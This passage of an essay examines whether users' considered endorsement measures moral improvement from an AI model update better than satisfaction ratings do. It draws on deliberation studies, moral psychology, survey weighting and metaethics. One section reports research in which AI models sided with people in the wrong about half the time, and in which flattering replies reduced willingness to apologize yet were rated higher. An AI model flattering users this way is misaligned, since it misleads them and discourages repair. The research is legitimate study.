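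- Speaking: people who stay silent in a discussion still answer the final survey, but their group can only examine what someone brings up. If Martin keeps his false belief about his father to himself, the company may wrongly conclude that his new view withstood discussion.
- Swaying others: if less fluent people adopt the views of the fluent people at their table, exposed and unexposed tables end up 4 points apart instead of 8. Reflection seems to have undone half of the influence, even if nobody heard a better argument.
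- Scoring: suppose 70% of each half approve of the change, and a scorer accepts the reasons behind 80% of the fluent users' approvals and 40% of the others'. Recorded endorsement is then 56% in one half and 28% in the other. The update can also affect the scores directly, because an assistant that often discusses duties to parents gives its users phrases and arguments about them. Exposed users may seem more reflective because of the very influence that the company is testing.

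### The objections of Sanders and Young

In "Against Deliberation", Sanders (1997) argues that when unequal people try to resolve conflicts by giving one another reasons, status affects who wins. Listeners judge an argument partly by who makes it and how smoothly. Time is also short, so the people who talk most and best tend to win, and they usually had more status to begin with. The outcome then reflects their social position but looks like the product of reason, which makes it harder to challenge. Sanders proposes testimony as an alternative, in which people describe their own experience and others have to listen.

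Her evidence came from studies of juries, which Siu (2017) reviews in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*. In most of them, men spoke more than women, and jurors with more education or higher-status jobs spoke more than the rest. Jurors who spoke more had more influence on the others. The more-educated jurors also discussed factual issues more often, but they contributed only marginally more facts.

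The political theorist Iris Marion Young objected that discussions give more credit to assertive and confrontational speech than to tentative or conciliatory speech, which favours men's habits over women's. People who make their case by telling a story are also at a disadvantage if only arguments count. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports a similar criticism from scholars, who say that people used to "rational" deliberation are often whiter, better educated and better off.

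Giving everyone equal speaking time would meet part of Sanders's objection but not Young's. Nadia could spend her full ten minutes describing how her father waits by the phone on Sundays, and a scorer who counts only arguments would record nothing.

The standard can also protect people without status, because it requires everyone to justify what they say. Where nobody has to give reasons, a confident person can announce a conclusion and rely on her status to get others to accept it.

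### Tests in real discussions

Siu, who helped to run Stanford's centre for deliberative polling, tested these objections on five American deliberative polls with 1,474 participants in 99 small groups. Men and women did not differ significantly in how long they spoke, how many words they used or how many statements they made. In a poll on health care and education, nonwhite participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes and white participants for 13.

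Siu tested for influence by checking whether each group moved towards or away from the average opinion of its more privileged members. If privilege made no difference, about half of the groups would move towards that average.

| More privileged members | Groups that moved towards their view | Range across the five polls |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 51.5% | 43.8–55.8% |
| People with a four-year degree | 54.2% | 44.8–71.4% |
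| People earning $60,000 or more | 52.6% | 47.9–61.7% |
| White people | 48.4% | 43.8–56.3% |

Siu also found that people who talked more did not pull others towards their opinions. This test covers only two of the five polls, because the transcripts of the other three did not identify speakers. The findings on speaking time appear to rest on the same two. The table records only the direction in which each group moved, so a group that moved a long way towards its graduates counts the same as one that barely moved. Education is probably the closest of the four traits to skill with words, and in one poll 71% of groups moved towards their more educated members.

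*Deliberative Distortions* uses far more data, with 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 deliberative polls. Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn define domination as discussion moving a group's average view towards the views of its socially advantaged members. They found no regular or strong domination, and the slight tendency they found was away from those members' views. The journal published an erratum in 2024, which readers can check for the exact figures. Even a strong pattern of domination would not have proved Sanders right, since a group can also move towards its advantaged members' views because they had better arguments.

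A European study looked at how well people spoke instead of where opinion went. Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, scored 944 speeches about immigration from 13 groups at an event in Brussels. They looked for six things: well-developed justification, appeals to the common good, respect for others' arguments, respect for migrants, questions and personal stories. For each person they took the best performance on each of the six, recorded whether it met a set standard, and estimated one underlying ability from the results:

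$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{person } i \text{ meets standard } j) = \gamma_j(\beta_i - \alpha_j).$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the person's ability, $\alpha_j$ is the difficulty of the standard, and $\gamma_j$ is how sharply the standard separates able speakers from less able ones. Working-class participants scored 0.39 lower than others, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of about 1. The gap came from Southern and especially Central and Eastern Europe, and the researchers detected none among Western Europeans. They also found no effect of gender or education, though they suspect that the age at which someone finished studying was too crude a measure of education.

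The scoring rules are relevant to Young's objection. Speech that supports a conclusion only with an illustration gets 1 out of 3 for justification, the same as speech that gives a reason barely connected to its conclusion. The rules credit stories under a separate heading, however, and people who gave sophisticated justifications also tended to tell stories. Gerber and colleagues conclude that the usual contrast between rational argument and storytelling may be misleading.

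Lower-scoring speakers were also more likely to say that they had kept some thoughts to themselves for fear of how others would react ($r = -0.28$), so some of them evidently had more to say than the researchers could score. People changed their opinions more often in groups where the quality of justification was high, but that quality did not predict which way they moved on immigration.

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) found larger inequalities in a laboratory experiment with 94 groups of five. Each group chose a rule for redistributing income, and the researchers varied how many women it included and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. When women were few and the majority decided, they spoke much less than men and had less authority in the group. The gap disappeared when the decision had to be unanimous, so that the few women could block it, or when women were numerous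 and the majority decided.

These results differ partly because the settings do. The laboratory groups and juries had to reach a joint decision, usually without a moderator, so whoever dominated the conversation could decide the result. In a deliberative poll, moderators draw out quiet people and everyone answers the final survey in private. The studies also measure different things, since Siu and Luskin's team tracked opinions while Gerber's team graded speech. A person can speak badly by the standards Gerber's team used without giving in to anyone.

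Grading people by their best performance also favours those who talk often. If every speech has a 10% chance of containing a sophisticated justification, someone who speaks ten times has a 65% chance of producing at least one, and someone who speaks twice has a 19% chance. Siu compared whole groups and found that those with more highly educated members gave fewer reasons. Siu suggests that people with status may feel less need to justify themselves, but a comparison between groups doesn't show which members left out their reasons.

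On this evidence, the company should worry more about how it scores users' answers than about fluent people winning the discussion, provided it trains its moderators and keeps the final survey private. It should still test for both, because social advantage is only a rough guide to fluency and would misclassify a persuasive bus driver or an inarticulate lawyer.

### Whether giving reasons shows endorsement

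Scoring people by the reasons they give makes sense only if those reasons have something to do with their approval. In 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues questioned this connection with a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and suffer no harm. Most participants called it wrong and gave reasons such as the risk of a disabled child. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, many dropped the reasons but kept the judgment, saying they couldn't explain it. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding, and argues that people usually reach moral judgments by intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

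Critics reply that these participants had reasons that the interviewer refused to accept. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found that many people did not believe the couple would escape harm, and that very few were dumbfounded once the researchers took this into account. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson argues that an act can be wrong because it was reckless, even if it turned out well. However, in later experiments by McHugh and colleagues, some participants again stood by a judgment while admitting they had no reason for it.

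Both sides of this dispute give the company a reason to keep Nadia's answer. If Haidt is right, Ruth may have thought of the reasons in her 200 words only after settling on her answer, as Nadia might have if she had written more. If the critics are right, Nadia may have good reasons that the survey didn't get her to state. Still, her lack of stated reasons doesn't show that her intuition is sound, because an assistant that had used her guilt to influence her could leave her just as sure and just as unable to say why. Fluent reasons are also weak evidence, since people can argue smoothly for choices they never made.

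Skill with arguments may also protect a view from scrutiny. Taber and Lodge (2006) asked students to evaluate arguments about gun control and affirmative action even-handedly. The students rated arguments for their own side as stronger, spent more effort attacking opposing arguments, and favoured their own side when they could choose what to read. These tendencies were strongest among students who knew a lot about politics, and their attitudes became more extreme.

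Later research disputes how general this is. In three large experiments, Guess and Coppock (2020) gave people evidence on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found no sign that unwelcome evidence made them more extreme. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) separated loyalty to a political group from what people already believed about the facts. They found no evidence that cognitive sophistication made people reason more in favour of their group, but fairly consistent evidence that it made them rely more on their prior beliefs. Relying on prior beliefs can be sensible, since someone with good grounds for a belief should demand strong evidence against it.

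Even this charitable reading is a problem for the company, because exposed users' prior beliefs include whatever the assistant taught them. Suppose the update raised agreement from 40% to 50% among both fluent and less fluent users. After a briefing with opposing arguments, agreement is 49% among the fluent users and 44% among the others. The fluent users may have understood the case for the new view better, or they may only have been better at fending off objections. Comparing them with fluent users from the unexposed group can help distinguish these explanations. If the unexposed fluent users also stay near their starting point of 40% after reading both sides, fluent people are probably holding on to whatever they believed before.

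### Scoring short answers by software

The company can't read a million explanations, so it would probably have a language model score them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) shows how such scoring works. The study used 1,500 answers, averaging 40 words, in which English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries described in two to five sentences how an AI should behave. For each value on a list, such as truthfulness or politeness, the coder recorded whether the person wanted it, rejected it, gave a mixed answer or did not mention it. One researcher produced the published figures, and a language model coded the same answers for comparison, under instructions to record only what the text clearly stated.

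There is a good reason for this rule, since a coder who infers more may fill the gaps with her own assumptions. But the rule can leave short answers with fewer recorded values even when their writers care about just as much. Imagine two people who hold the same six values, and suppose each sentence they write mentions one of the six at random. The chance that a particular value appears somewhere in $n$ sentences is

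$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^n.$$

That is 31% for someone who writes two sentences and 60% for someone who writes five. On average, the coder records 1.8 values for the first person and 3.6 for the second.

This bias could produce a false finding of influence. If the updated assistant has given exposed users more to say, so that they write five sentences while unexposed users write two, recorded concern for parents would be 60% among exposed users and 31% among unexposed users. The company would report a 29-point shift even though nobody's values had changed.

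Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that people who leave out a value have not necessarily rejected it, and that they may take for granted what AI already does well. Yet in their regressions on the most requested values, they count omitting a value the same as rejecting it. People with graduate or professional degrees were about 11 percentage points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness, but about 9 points less likely to ask for friendliness and support. If longer answers fully explained these differences, people with these degrees should have mentioned both more often. But the regressions don't include answer length, and the researchers acknowledge that the group differences might not appear if they asked about each value directly.

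Two careful readers can also disagree about what an answer states. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.49 between the two human coders and 0.55 between a human and the model on the same sample. The model also recorded more values than the human did, so if a company switched from human coders to the model between surveys, its users would appear to hold more values even if their answers had not changed.

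Language models that grade answers can also favour long ones, as Zheng and colleagues showed in 2023 for models that judge chatbots. The company can test for this before it relies on a scorer. An editor takes a few hundred real answers and rewrites each in fewer and plainer words without dropping any point. If the rewritten answers score lower, the scorer is grading style. The researchers should run this test separately on answers from exposed and unexposed users.

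### Remedies and their limits

The company can ask for choices instead of essays. It might show Nadia two short conversations about a job abroad, one in which the assistant mentions her father once and one in which it mentions him in every reply, and ask which kind of influence she would accept. The company could learn a good deal about her standards from a dozen such pairs without requiring her to explain them, and she could listen to the conversations if reading is hard. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that comparisons don't show why someone prefers an option or how strongly, and that they leave no room for a concern the researcher never thought of. An optional spoken comment after each choice would recover some of this missing information.

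Spoken interviews help people who talk more easily than they write, and interviews in a first language help users like Tomas, who left home to find work. But in Brussels, where everyone spoke their mother tongue through interpreters, working-class participants still scored lower. A good interviewer can ask Nadia what she means by "He's my dad" but may also suggest an answer to her, so everyone should get the same follow-up questions.

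Equal speaking time is easy to enforce online. In Siu's online polls, participants joined a visible queue, and moderators could change its order or mute someone who spoke too long. But equal time does not guarantee that others listen. A group may also contain only one person who finds such discussions difficult. The Carnegie Endowment suggests inviting extra people from groups that would otherwise go unheard, and cites Australia's 2001 deliberative polls on reconciliation with Indigenous communities. The company could likewise invite more users with little schooling, then reduce their weight in the totals to match their share of all users.

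Weighting can also go the other way and give more weight to people who are too rare among those who finish. This works if the less fluent people who stay resemble those who leave. In an invented survey, 500 fluent and 500 less fluent users start, and the company wants to know how many approve of the change:

| | Started | Finished | Approve among finishers | Approve among leavers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
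| Fluent | 500 | 450 | 40% | 40% |
| Less fluent | 500 | 200 | 60% | 20% |

Of the 650 people who finish, 300 approve, or 46%. To correct for the higher dropout rate among less fluent users, the researcher gives the more fluent and less fluent halves equal weight and gets 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 50%. But only 380 of the original 1,000 users approve, or 38%. Weighting increases the error because the less fluent users who finished also represent those who dropped out, who approved less often. Perhaps users who found the assistant preachy were the least willing to write about it at length.

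To correct this bias, the company has to reach some of the people who left and ask them something easier, because no formula can correct it from the finishers' answers alone. For example, it could phone a random 60 of the 300 less fluent leavers and ask a single question. If 12 of them approve, the estimate for the whole group is 20%, and the corrected total is 38%. The small sample adds a margin of error of about three points to that total, much less than the 12-point error it removes. The callers have to be persistent, since leavers who also refuse the phone call may differ from those who answer.

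The company should also publish its results separately by education. An average influence of 8 points doesn't show the difference between 4 points among fluent users and 12 among the rest, and an assistant may have the most influence on users who find it hardest to argue back. The study needs twice as many people to give each half the precision originally planned for the whole sample. Years of schooling are a poor measure of fluency, so the researchers should also compare people by how much they wrote about an unrelated subject before the updated assistant could give them new things to say about their parents.

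## Does endorsement track moral improvement better than satisfaction does?

Even a survey that reached every user and scored them all fairly would show only how many approve of the change. Whether their approval makes the change an improvement or is only a sign of one depends on what moral improvement is.

On the constitutive reading, surviving reflection is part of what makes a change an improvement. If Ruth's new view of her duties would stand up to the right kind of scrutiny, nothing else has to be true for it to be better than her old one. On the evidential reading, improvement is separate from surviving reflection, and might be a closer match with what children owe their parents. Ruth's approval is then evidence of improvement, but it can be sincere and still wrong, so the company has to compare it with other evidence.

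The evidential reading gives an exact sense to the question of which measure tracks improvement better. Let $I$ mean that a change is an improvement, and let $M$ be a favourable verdict, such as five stars or a considered endorsement. The value of the verdict as evidence is the ratio

$$\frac{\Pr(M \mid I)}{\Pr(M \mid \text{not } I)}.$$

Suppose users would endorse 80% of improvements and 50% of other changes. An endorsement is then 1.6 times as likely for an improvement as for another change, so it raises a 50% chance of improvement to 62%. Suppose they would also give five stars to 60% of improvements and 75% of other changes. A five-star rating is then 0.8 times as likely for an improvement as for another change, so it should lower a 50% chance of improvement to 44%.

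Nobody can calculate these ratios for views about family duty, because that would require a list of changes already known to be improvements. Researchers can estimate them only where nearly everyone agrees on the answer, and hope that the estimates carry over to questions where people disagree. The constitutive reading still requires such estimates, because people answering a ten-minute survey might endorse a change for the worse, even though people reflecting perfectly would, by definition, never do so.

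### Constructivists, realists and pragmatists

Constructivists hold that a certain way of reasoning produces moral truths rather than discovering them. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues that people can step back from any impulse and ask whether to act on it, and that having a reason to act just means that the impulse has passed this scrutiny. The best argument for the position is that people can question a value only by relying on other things they believe and care about. Suppose Ruth doubts that she owes her father her Saturdays. Once she has answered every objection that she can recognize as one, a critic who insists that the duty might still not exist has given her nothing to act on.

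The result may depend on the values a person starts with. Sharon Street, who defends a version in which a person's values can be judged only by her other values, accepts that a perfectly consistent person who valued cruelty would have reason to be cruel. Korsgaard disagrees because she thinks that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity in herself and in others. If Street is right, the same new view could be an improvement in Ruth but not in Tomas.

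Realists hold that moral truth does not depend on anyone's approval. They can point out that whole societies have been wrong after long thought. Educated slaveholders read the arguments against slavery, replied to them and went on approving of it. A realist can say that they were mistaken, and would have been even if their reasoning had been flawless by their own standards. Realism also fits how Ruth thinks about her decision, since she asks what she owes her father, not what she would approve of. But a realist has to explain why reflection should lead towards the truth. Ruth's starting convictions came from her upbringing and her society, and reflection that begins from distorted convictions may only make them more consistent.

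Pragmatists think people can test a moral view by living with it. In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), John Dewey distinguished what is desired, which is a fact about what someone wants, from what is desirable, which is a judgment that the thing would still be worth wanting in light of its causes and effects. He drew the same distinction between what is satisfying and what is satisfactory. When Ruth gave the conversation five stars, she reported that it satisfied her. To learn whether it was satisfactory, she would have to find out how it influenced her and what it led to.

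Elizabeth Anderson has developed an account of what John Stuart Mill called "experiments in living". Mill's father raised him on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good, and at twenty Mill fell into a depression that the theory could neither explain nor cure. Poetry helped him recover. In a 1991 article, Anderson reads the episode as evidence against Bentham's theory, since Mill had lived by it and it had failed him. In later work on the abolition of slavery, she argues that powerful people's moral reasoning tends to serve their own position, and that they often correct it only when the people they have wronged resist.

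In *Moral Progress* (2021), Philip Kitcher describes progress as solving problems rather than approaching a fixed goal, much as doctors can cure a disease without a theory of perfect health. To find and solve moral problems, he proposes a conversation that includes every affected point of view, relies on no false beliefs about the world, and aims at an outcome everyone could live with. Ruth would have to talk with her father and her brother, and all three would have to want a solution they could all accept.

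A critic can reply that someone still has to decide what counts as a problem. If Ruth's Saturdays exhaust her, that may be evidence against the duty, or it may be part of fulfilling it. A pragmatist can reduce this difficulty by asking her to commit in advance to a test, such as "If I resent him by the summer and he is no safer, I was wrong." This makes the experiment harder to reinterpret afterwards, though she already relies on a moral view when she chooses the test.

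A constructivist would improve the conditions in which users reflect, a realist would look for evidence independent of users' approval, and a pragmatist would track what happens to everyone involved. On all three views, a user's pleasure at the end of a chat does not alone show whether the user has improved morally.

### People prefer the adviser who takes their side

Almost everyone agrees that people who have wronged someone should be willing to put it right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used such cases to study sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with users and flatter them excessively. They selected 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post selected, the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Eleven AI models took the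 poster's side in 51% of these cases on average.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined being the wrongdoer in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or agreed with the community. In the last experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. These are the estimated effects of the flattering replies compared with the disapproving ones, in points on seven-point scales:

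| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person. About 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. In the online shop that Liang and colleagues built, immediate ratings did not distinguish a good adviser from a misleading one. In this study, participants rated the flattering replies higher, so a company that trained its assistant on such ratings would be training it to make users less likely to apologize.

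The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or address their point of view, which may explain part of the effect. Participants often called the flattering model "objective" or "fair." Cheng and colleagues also found that readers who were told a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who were told it came from a person, but the reply influenced both groups' judgment equally.

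The experiments have limits as evidence about moral improvement. The chatbots either endorsed people's conduct or disapproved of it, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from disapproval pushing people to apologize, as well as from flattery discouraging them. In the experiment on real conflicts, nobody established who had been in the wrong. If a participant's sister had bullied her for years, more willingness to apologize would not be moral improvement. The imagined disputes give better evidence because the community had judged them, although its verdicts reflect the norms of one online forum.

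These results are strong evidence against using satisfaction to measure moral improvement, but they don't show that endorsement would do better. Someone who has become more confident because of flattery may be just as confident a month later. A researcher could test endorsement by repeating the experiment and, a week after the chat, asking participants to read the other person's account of the dispute and then say whether they are glad of the reply's influence on them. Endorsement would do better than satisfaction on this test if participants now favoured the disapproving reply, but not if they still favoured the flattering one.

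The updated assistant is in some ways the opposite of a flatterer. When Daniel complains that his mother keeps calling during work, it asks who else she has to talk to, and he presses thumbs-down. A company that looked only at ratings would remove this question whether or not it helped him.

### Does moral reasoning change what people do?

Researchers can use ethics classes to observe people's conduct as well as their opinions. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) studied 730 students at the University of California, Riverside. The students read a ten-page article against eating factory-farmed meat and then attended a 50-minute class on it. Half of the class sections began with a film that included footage from factory farms. Among students who answered questionnaires before and after, the share who agreed that eating such meat is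 unethical rose from 37% to 54%.

The researchers could match 113 of the students to their campus purchases. Meat was in 30% of these purchases before the class and 23% afterwards. The figure stayed at about 30% for 226 students who were not taking the courses. Opinions shifted about equally with and without the film. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 21% among students who saw the film and from 30% to 25% among those who did not, though the second drop was barely significant.

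So an hour of argument can change what people buy for lunch. However, students' stated opinions were a weak guide to what they bought. Students who called eating meat unethical bought it in 20% of their later purchases, compared with 26% for the others. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also review earlier studies in which professional ethicists, who spend their careers on such arguments, behaved no better than other professors on many measures, including how well they stayed in touch with their mothers. If the company knows only that Ruth endorses a duty to visit her father, it knows little about how often she goes.

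The change may not last either. In another trial, by Jalil and colleagues, economics students heard about meat's effects on the climate and health. Their meat purchases fell from about 58% to 54%, then returned to roughly the old level by the end of the academic year.

The comparison students in Riverside were not randomly assigned, so something else about the philosophy courses could have affected purchases. *Changing Hearts and Plates* avoids this weakness by randomly giving students either an animal-advocacy pamphlet or a placebo pamphlet that did not mention diet, then using records of more than 200,000 food purchases.

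The main difficulty, which even a perfect control group wouldn't remove, is that the required article argued for one side, although the teaching assistants presented both in class. The researchers chose the subject partly because philosophers who write about it broadly agree that eating less factory-farmed meat is better. The study therefore shows that people moved toward the article's position, which the researchers had good reasons to think was right, but it doesn't show that reflection led them there without help. A reader who sees nothing wrong with eating meat could take the same numbers as evidence that a one-sided assignment leads students astray. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest this reader would have a point, since their two chatbots each won people over to a rival moral theory.

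### When the order of the cases changes the verdict

Approval is poor evidence of moral improvement if it depends on which case a person considered first. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order of the cases affected all three groups about equally, and also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

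Their follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Some of them judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar: flipping a switch to divert it onto a track where it kills one person, and pushing a hiker in front of it. Of those who considered the switch first, 24% rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 45% of those who considered the push first. People who have just condemned the push tend to judge the switch more harshly than they otherwise would.

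Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, with a median of 98 seconds on the first boxcar case compared with 49, but the order of the cases influenced them just as much. The effect was also not detectably smaller among philosophers who said they had expertise on these problems, or who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the pair of acts equally in one order and 56% in the other. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a Daily Nous guest post by researchers in the field, later work has confirmed the findings.

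This is limited evidence about Ruth. She has thought about her father for far longer than the minute and a half people spent on a stranger on a railway track, and she can return to her own case many times. The order of the cases can also be informative, since someone who sees the push first may notice a feature of the switch that they would otherwise have missed. In the follow-up, the order no longer affected philosophers' support for the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, so general convictions may be steadier than judgments about single cases.

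If the company randomizes the order in which users consider things, order will affect exposed and unexposed users equally and won't bias the comparison between them. The order in which the assistant raises things is harder to deal with. If the assistant always mentions the father's needs before the salary, that order is part of its influence, and a reflection exercise that uses the same order will repeat that influence and seem to confirm it.

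### Asking which value is wiser

A researcher can ask whether a change would make someone wiser, rather than whether people approve of it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tested a procedure based on this question in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), with 500 people chosen to resemble the American population. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed each person about how an AI should answer a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asked what they paid attention to when they made similar choices, and people who began with a slogan had to say what it was meant to protect. The chatbot then turned each person's answers into a "values card", a short list of these considerations.

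A person considers value $v_a$ "wiser" than $v_b$ in a certain context if, once she has learned to choose by $v_a$, she no longer needs $v_b$ there. Value $v_a$ may clarify what was important about $v_b$, or balance $v_b$ with something else that matters. Participants read stories, written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. When most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

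They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages by their incoming links. This can produce a different winner than a vote would. Suppose that, of 100 users, 45 would base their choice on keeping their own plans, 40 on doing what a good child does, and 15 on finding out what a parent needs and how much they can keep giving. The first value would win a vote. But if most people in the two larger groups see the third value as an advance on their own, it would rank first in the graph.

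Klingefjord and colleagues report an example from the abortion question. In 60 conversations, a participant said that she had had or considered an abortion. The value that came up most often in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the ranking as more people took part, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. The procedure gave more weight to relevant experience without anyone naming the experts in advance, though this example covers only one value on one question.

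Asking what is wiser comes closer to moral improvement than asking what people like, because the answer has to explain how the new value deals with what was right in the old one. Ruth could say that her new view still leaves room for a career, or that it pushes her career aside. But people still make this judgment by reflecting, so it can't serve as an outside check on reflection. Much of the persuasion may also come from the stories, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A simple test would be to reverse each story and show that version to half of the participants. If 70% of those who read the original say that moving from "my own plans" to "his needs" is a gain in wisdom, and 65% of the others say the same about moving back, then the result depends mostly on how the story is told.

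The researchers also showed participants where their own value stood in the final graph, beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. Of the participants, 89% agreed that their value's place was fair. This shows that people accepted the ranking, but they could have accepted it even if it were mistaken.

The original 2024 study has had successors. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) counts the moral graph among "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people care about that are meant to guide institutions as well as AI. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord raised $5,550 to fine-tune an open-source model using synthetic data. The 2024 study left open whether users would prefer a model trained on a moral graph. They might not, and given how much people liked the flattering replies, their preference would be a poor test of the model's wisdom.

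### The people who never used the assistant

Every measure so far relies on answers from the person whose views changed, but many of the effects fall on other people. Ruth's father now has her company on Saturdays but may lose some privacy. Her brother may have less to do, or Ruth may start telling him that he does too little. A paid carer may lose a day's wages. Ruth can reflect for a year and sincerely endorse her new view without learning about any of these effects, because nobody has told her.

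In an invented survey, the company compares its update with a rival version that encourages users to protect their own time. It asks each group whether they accept the effects of the change in the user's views:

| | More care for parents | Protect your own time |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 70% | 85% |
| Parents | 60% | 30% |
| Siblings | 45% | 35% |
| Paid carers | 40% | 50% |
| Average of the four groups | 54% | 50% |
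| Lowest of the four | 40% | 30% |

If only users count, the rival version wins easily. If all four groups count equally, it loses. More generally, let users' verdicts have weight $w$ and let the other three groups share the rest. The two versions are equal when

$$70w + 48.3(1-w) = 85w + 38.3(1-w),$$

which gives $w = 0.4$. Anyone who thinks that the users' own verdict should count for more than 40% will prefer the version that protects their time. No survey can supply this weight, because it expresses how much a person's relatives may demand of her, which is close to the question that the company hoped to avoid.

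Averages also don't show what happens within families. Given the figures for the first version, all four people could accept the change in anywhere from 0 to 40% of families. To find the actual share, the company has to link the answers by family. It also needs families of unexposed users for comparison, since some siblings would be quarrelling about their parents anyway.

The theories of improvement differ on why these verdicts matter. For Kitcher, a moral change that the father and brother could not live with has not yet solved the problem, so their acceptance is part of the standard. A realist would take their answers as testimony from people who can see things Ruth can't. On Street's view, their answers matter to the extent that Ruth's own values give them weight, and her values give them a good deal.

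None of these theories requires giving each relative a veto. Abolition was an improvement even though it harmed slaveholders' interests and they objected to it. Ruth's brother may object only because he had been leaving everything to her. The company should therefore ask people what they have lost, and separately whether they think the new arrangement is unfair. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an arrangement is wrong if someone could reasonably reject it, so the most serious individual complaint may matter more than any average. Deciding which complaints are reasonable again takes moral judgment.

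These people are awkward to survey. If the company writes to Ruth's father about her new view of him, it reveals what she discussed in private. If users forward the survey themselves, those on bad terms with their families will be the least likely to do so. The company can avoid part of this problem by recruiting pairs of users and parents before the update and randomly assigning which users receive it. It can later ask the parents how much help they get and whether they are content with it, without mentioning the assistant. Any average difference between the parents of exposed and unexposed users is an effect of the update.

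Parents' verdicts require as much care to interpret as users' do. A father who has learned to expect little may say he is fine, which would be an example of an adaptive preference. Another may be delighted that his daughter has given up her career. A mother with dementia may be unable to answer, and the relative who answers for her may be the one with the most to gain.

### Checks that do not depend on users' approval

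Some other signs of improvement don't depend on the user's judgment of herself. The company could collect all of them in the two-by-two experiment, but each can overstate or understate improvement.

Fewer factual errors can be a sign of moral improvement, since a better moral view should not rest on false beliefs. Researchers can therefore quiz users who were and weren't exposed to the AI on relevant facts, such as how safe their parents are at home. But a better-informed user can still become morally worse. A son might learn exactly how long his mother can manage alone and how rarely she complains, and use this to visit as little as possible. A user can also improve despite a factual mistake, as when a son overestimates how lonely his father is and starts calling every week, which they both enjoy.

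**Consistency across like cases.** Each user judges pairs of short cases that differ only in a detail she has said is irrelevant, such as whether the child is a son or a daughter. If the update leads people to expect daughters to move home and sons to telephone, this check would detect it. But someone who thinks that nobody owes parents anything can be consistent too. Consistency can also drop because a person has learned to see a difference. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, reflection lowered the share of people who judged the two boxcar cases alike from 54% to 39%. Whether they became less consistent or more discerning depends on whether the cases are alike, which is a moral question. The company should also randomize the order of the pairs, since order alone had a large effect on philosophers.

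Another check is whether the people affected accept the result. This would catch the update that tells users to protect their time at their parents' expense. It fails when an unjust arrangement suits almost everyone. In Nadia's family, her parents and all three siblings may be content that she stayed, and may have taught her to be content too. The check also fails when an improvement ends an unfair advantage and the people who lose it protest.

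**Persistence after exposure ends.** A view that needs constant prompting is hardly the user's own. To test for this, the company can return half of the exposed users to the old assistant and survey everyone some months later. If $A_E$ is agreement among users still exposed, $A_W$ among those returned to the old assistant and $A_U$ among those never exposed, the share of the influence that persists is

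$$\frac{A_W - A_U}{A_E - A_U}.$$

With 55%, 52% and 40%, persistence is 12/15, or 80%. But persistence is weak evidence that a change was good. False beliefs can persist as well as true ones, and Martin's will last until somebody corrects it. Good changes can fade because habits are strong, as the students' lunches suggest.

Passing several of these checks is stronger evidence of improvement when the checks are independent. If each had a ratio of 1.5 and they were independent, given whether the change is an improvement, passing all four would multiply the odds by $1.5^4$, or about 5, and raise an even chance to 84%. If one common cause produced all four results, together they would be little more informative than a single check, which raises an even chance to 60%. For example, a confident culture that expects daughters to care for their parents could pass all four by having accurate beliefs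 about care, applying its rule to every daughter alike, satisfying most families and keeping its views for life. Disagreement between the checks is often more informative than agreement. If users endorse the change but their siblings reject it, or a view persists among people who fail the quiz, the company can see what to investigate.

### When to trust which measure

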